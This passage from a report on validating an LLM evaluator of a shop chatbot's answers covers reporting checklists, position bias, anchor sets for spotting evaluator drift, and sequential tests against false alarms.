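| Ties and "cannot assess" | State how many there were and how the study handled them | – |
| Combining verdicts | State whether results are per criterion, per item or pooled | – |
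| Order of two answers | – | Test both orders |
| Repeat runs | – | At least three, with stored responses switched off |
| Data | – | At least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness |

Rao and Callison-Burch's list suits the shop better because the shop's evaluator gives one yes-or-no verdict per answer. The item about combining verdicts would matter if the evaluator checked each sentence separately. If it wrongly flagged 3% of faithful sentences and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 14% of faithful five-sentence answers. Someone who saw only the 3% figure would badly underestimate how many answers staff have to check.

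Norman and colleagues' protocol adds tests that a confusion matrix can't replace, and the shop can adapt them. The shop has no pairs of answers to swap, but it can reorder the help-page extracts and see whether the verdict changes. It would learn more from two samples of its own answers, such as one about returns and one about deliveries, than from two public benchmarks.

The protocol's cut-off for position bias should also be used with caution. An evaluator with highly repeatable verdicts should choose the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's rate was only 4.7 percentage points from 50% on MT-Bench, but it reversed 38% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the answers swapped places. An evaluator that passes on one dataset may therefore fail on another, and studies should also report how often individual verdicts change.

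Neither list covers how researchers chose the items, whether the labellers were blind to the evaluator's verdicts, or whether the evaluator detects planted errors. Arawjo's checklist fills some of these gaps. It covers the exact model version and prompt, how items were sampled, how labellers were recruited, how well they agreed with each other, and steps to keep tuning data out of the validation set. The shop should add its sampling weights, the number of unfaithful answers, its reasons for excluding any items, and the results for each kind of damage. If the shop also uses the evaluator to estimate the overall failure rate, it can reuse the labels to correct that estimate, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

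### When to validate again

Both the evaluator and the answers it judges can change after the study. If the flag rate suddenly doubles, the chatbot may have got worse or the evaluator may have become stricter. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting drop in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the system writing them has a problem, but a stricter evaluator would cause the same drop.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have labelled. The current evaluator regularly judges these items again. Because the items and their labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between the evaluator's scores and the human ones must come from the evaluator. Sunkavalli's fixed set of essays worked similarly.

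Frequent checks create a statistical problem. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and these chances add up. When Li ran such a test after every new judgment, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method avoids this by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each anchor item, the program updates it:

new score = old score × (1 + bet × shift in the gap between evaluator and human)

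The program sets the size of the bet using only earlier items. If the evaluator hasn't changed, the score does not tend to rise, and the chance that it will ever reach 40 is at most 1 in 40, however often anyone checks. The program keeps one score to detect a harsher evaluator and another to detect a more lenient one, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. In Li's tests, the method correctly identified the evaluator as the cause in all 60 runs after a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the evaluator received a stricter prompt, which also set off the alarm for the product itself, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

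An anchor set can't show whether customers have started asking different questions. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged evaluator can lose its agreement with people because the cases have changed. The shop therefore needs fresh labels too. Kong and colleagues collected about 300 a week during their tests. At the shop, 300 random answers would contain about 18 unfaithful ones, which would give a recall estimate with a margin of about 18 points. The shop would need three or four weeks of labels to get back to a margin of 10. Meanwhile, it can track how often the evaluator answers "cannot assess", if the evaluator has that option. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a change in this rate is often the first sign of trouble, and the rate takes no extra work to measure.

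Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's model, prompt, rubric or settings | Judge the validation set and the damaged answers again |
| The chatbot's model, the products or the language | Label a new random sample, and make new damaged answers from it |
| The anchor set shows a shift | Find out what changed in the evaluator, then test it as a new version |
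| The flag rate or "cannot assess" rate changes, but the anchor set doesn't | Label recent answers to find out whether the chatbot or the questions changed |

Even a small improvement to the prompt is a reason to rerun the tests, because *PromptOps* warns that fixing known failures can cause new ones in cases the evaluator used to judge correctly. If the shop changes the prompt after reading the evaluator's mistakes on the validation set, that set becomes tuning data. The shop can still use it to check whether old problems have returned, but needs newly labelled answers to measure the new version's recall.
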